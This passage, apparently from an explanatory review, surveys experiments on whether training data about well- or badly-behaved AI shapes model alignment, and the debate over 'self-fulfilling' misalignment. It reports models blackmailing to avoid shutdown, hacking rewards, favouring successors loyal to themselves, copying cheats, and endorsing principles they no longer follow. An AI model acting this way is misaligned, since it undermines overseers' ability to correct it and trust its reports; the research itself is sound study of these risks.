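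Four versions of a smaller model each went through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, to test whether the effect would last. The versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. That is encouraging, but the test didn't include a version trained on stories alone. The rewards also favoured the same kind of conduct as the documents, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a reward favoured something else.

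Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. The formula above suggests why. Suppose a badly designed reward favours blackmail over the honest alternative by 5β, which multiplies the odds of blackmail by exp(5), or about 148. The model trained without the extra stories would then go from choosing blackmail 40 per cent of the time to 99 per cent, and the model trained with them would go from 17 per cent to 97 per cent.

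They also don't know which features of the stories matter. They believe the psychological themes help, but accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might help just as much.

### Changing the text from the start

Anthropic used its documents to train models already pretrained on web text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on 550 billion tokens of web text and another on a version without most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the full text plus about 1 per cent model-written documents, which described AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other. These documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plots.

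Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues had written documents about most of the situations but held back 1,503 questions. The table shows how often each model chose the worse action before any training as an assistant.

| What the model read | Situations covered by the documents (%) | Held-back situations (%) |
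|---|---|---|
| All the web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| All the web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| All the web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The 9 per cent partly reflects preparation for the test, since about 2,800 documents showed the right choice for each question. The 6 per cent is more convincing, though the held-back questions concerned the same sorts of danger in the same two-option format. The models hardly differed on general personality traits such as extraversion, so the documents seem to have had a fairly narrow effect.

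All four models then went through the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the worse action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary web text. Training on text about well-behaved AI lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

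### When novels didn't help

Tice and colleagues also tried training on fiction alone. One collection had 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a benevolent AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another had 28,872 original stories about a character that follows a list of good principles. Training on either collection worked much worse than training on the short documents about specific dilemmas.

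Length may partly explain the difference. The rewritten works averaged about 169,000 tokens and the original stories about 12,000, while the short documents averaged roughly 740. Most of a novel's text is scenery and plot, and in these stories the AI often wasn't the main character. Anthropic's 12,000 stories averaged only 2,500 tokens and described the AI's decisions and thoughts. But the short documents also resembled the test questions far more closely, and that alone could explain the difference.

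The two groups' results are therefore compatible. Short stories that concentrate on an AI's choices appear to help, but adding a kind AI to a long adventure does little to improve the model's choices in a dilemma about shutdown. Nobody has yet compared human-written stories about an AI with model-written ones of the same length and subject, so it is unclear whether good writing would make any difference.

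### How easily later training overrides the prior

Developers now put models through far more reinforcement learning than Tice and colleagues did. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI (2026) trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and training as an assistant. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, one on documents about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

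On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read about AI mostly did equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had not. When the copies worked as agents, all three had about the same average score. Reading about bad conduct sometimes led to better conduct than reading about good conduct.

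OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to questions of alignment, however the characters behaved. The result also supports the doubt about Anthropic's first comparison, in which the other model was given no documents in place of the stories. However, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than the other two on a version of the blackmail test. OpenAI tried only one collection of documents, so a different collection might work better.

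Model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and others introduced in 2026, trains a model on documents about its specification to influence what it learns from later examples. Suppose a pharmacy robot's training examples always show it buying the cheapest medicine from the most honest supplier. The robot could learn to value thrift or honesty from these examples, and documents it read beforehand could influence which. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) says Li's group was the first to show that such documents can improve behaviour that the later examples don't cover.

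Baines and colleagues tested how robust this is in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that clearly favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation.

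The model's response to those 164 examples wasn't unreasonable. The other 8,028 gave no evidence about which motive was right, so all the evidence pointed towards price. This is a safety problem because a developer can't expect to keep every mistaken example out of a large training set. It also means asking a model about its principles is a poor way to check whether it still acts on them.

The documents only partly helped the models follow rules that the examples never showed. Adherence to two such rules rose from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed an AI applying these rules with general descriptions. This modestly supports using stories over bare statements of principle, since a story shows a rule in use.

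Another version of the experiment used reinforcement learning instead of examples. Afterward, a model trained on text about the charter followed it only 8 points more often than one that wasn't. The reward here was equally consistent with both motives, whereas Anthropic's rewards for harmlessness agreed with its documents. That could explain why the effect lasted in Anthropic's experiment and nearly disappeared in this one, although the models and tasks also differed. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once per setting.

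### Early or late

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents near the end of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading them throughout. After training as assistants, models given the documents late chose the worse action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models given them throughout. If this result holds generally, a developer can improve an existing model without pretraining a new one.

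Minder and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of text. They inserted short comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reacts in the first person to what it has just read, in line with a constitution. Models trained on the comments from the beginning chose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but models trained on them only in the final stage didn't. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points for one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Starting late was enough to improve resistance to users who try to trick a model into causing harm.

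These comments can separate what a text depicts from what the developer endorses. In the novel about the plague town, the merchant could still threaten to burn the medicine, and an assistant's objection would follow. The model would learn to predict both, but it would need later training to speak as the assistant. When Minder and colleagues did this training with ordinary chat examples that didn't match the assistant in the comments, much of the benefit disappeared.

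### Does fiction about hostile AI do harm?

Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) warns that predictions of badly behaved AI might help bring it about, because models learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the blackmail came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Finn's *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) compares the situation to parents telling toddlers about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something going right.

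Tice and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence for this view, because the models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Removing most of that text cut bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent. A 2025 Anthropic experiment provides further evidence. Models trained on invented articles that described Claude as often hacking its rewards later hacked more than models trained on articles that described it as never doing so.

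In *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026), Simon Lermen disputes Anthropic's explanation. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it.) The blackmail scenario contains an affair and an imminent shutdown, which have little purpose in a story unless somebody uses the affair to prevent the shutdown. Claude could have learned what comes next from stories about people, such as an employee who blackmails a boss to keep a job. Or reinforcement learning could have given it a weak tendency to seek power. Training on thousands of positive stories might suppress the blackmail in either case, so the success of that training doesn't show what caused the blackmail.

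Commenters on Lermen's post replied that the positive stories at least show that the prior affects behaviour even after some training as an assistant. They are right, but this supports a weaker claim than the one about evil AI in internet text. Tice and colleagues' filter can't settle the matter either, because it removed news and technical writing about AI along with the fiction. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised bad choices by only 6 points on the situations those documents covered and not at all on the others. The model trained on these documents behaved better than the one trained only on the ordinary web after both were trained as assistants.

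Lermen also argues that a highly capable AI wouldn't need stories to discover that power is useful. Whatever its goal, it could work out that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding. The forecasting group AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be rather than the Terminator. In the 2025 experiment with invented articles, even simple further training aimed at behaviour removed most of the extra hacking.

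These arguments are strongest for situations that later training covers. Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis concerns situations that training doesn't cover, so Claude's good behaviour in ordinary chats is weak evidence against the diagnosis. What people write about AI does seem to influence models in those situations, but nobody has shown that hostile fiction in particular caused the blackmail. A better test would remove only stories about hostile AI from one model's pretraining data and only stories about human blackmailers from another's, then give both models the same later training and the same scenario.

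Neither Lermen nor the AI Futures Project thinks writers should stop describing dangerous AI. If such text does harm, developers can change their models' training data instead. Lermen tentatively favours leaving out fiction about purely evil AIs but keeping technical discussion of the risks. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problem text. One alternative is to label some bad examples so that a model learns to recognise the rest. Another is to publish more stories about benevolent AI, and one organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for them.

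Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI worked far better than filtering out bad examples. In many of those documents, the AI considers the harmful action and explains why it won't take it. A model that has read nothing about such temptations has no example of an AI resisting one. But Vaid's agents copied cheats even when the record marked them as rejected, so a developer should test whether a model has learned to refuse the harmful action or has only picked up the idea of taking it.
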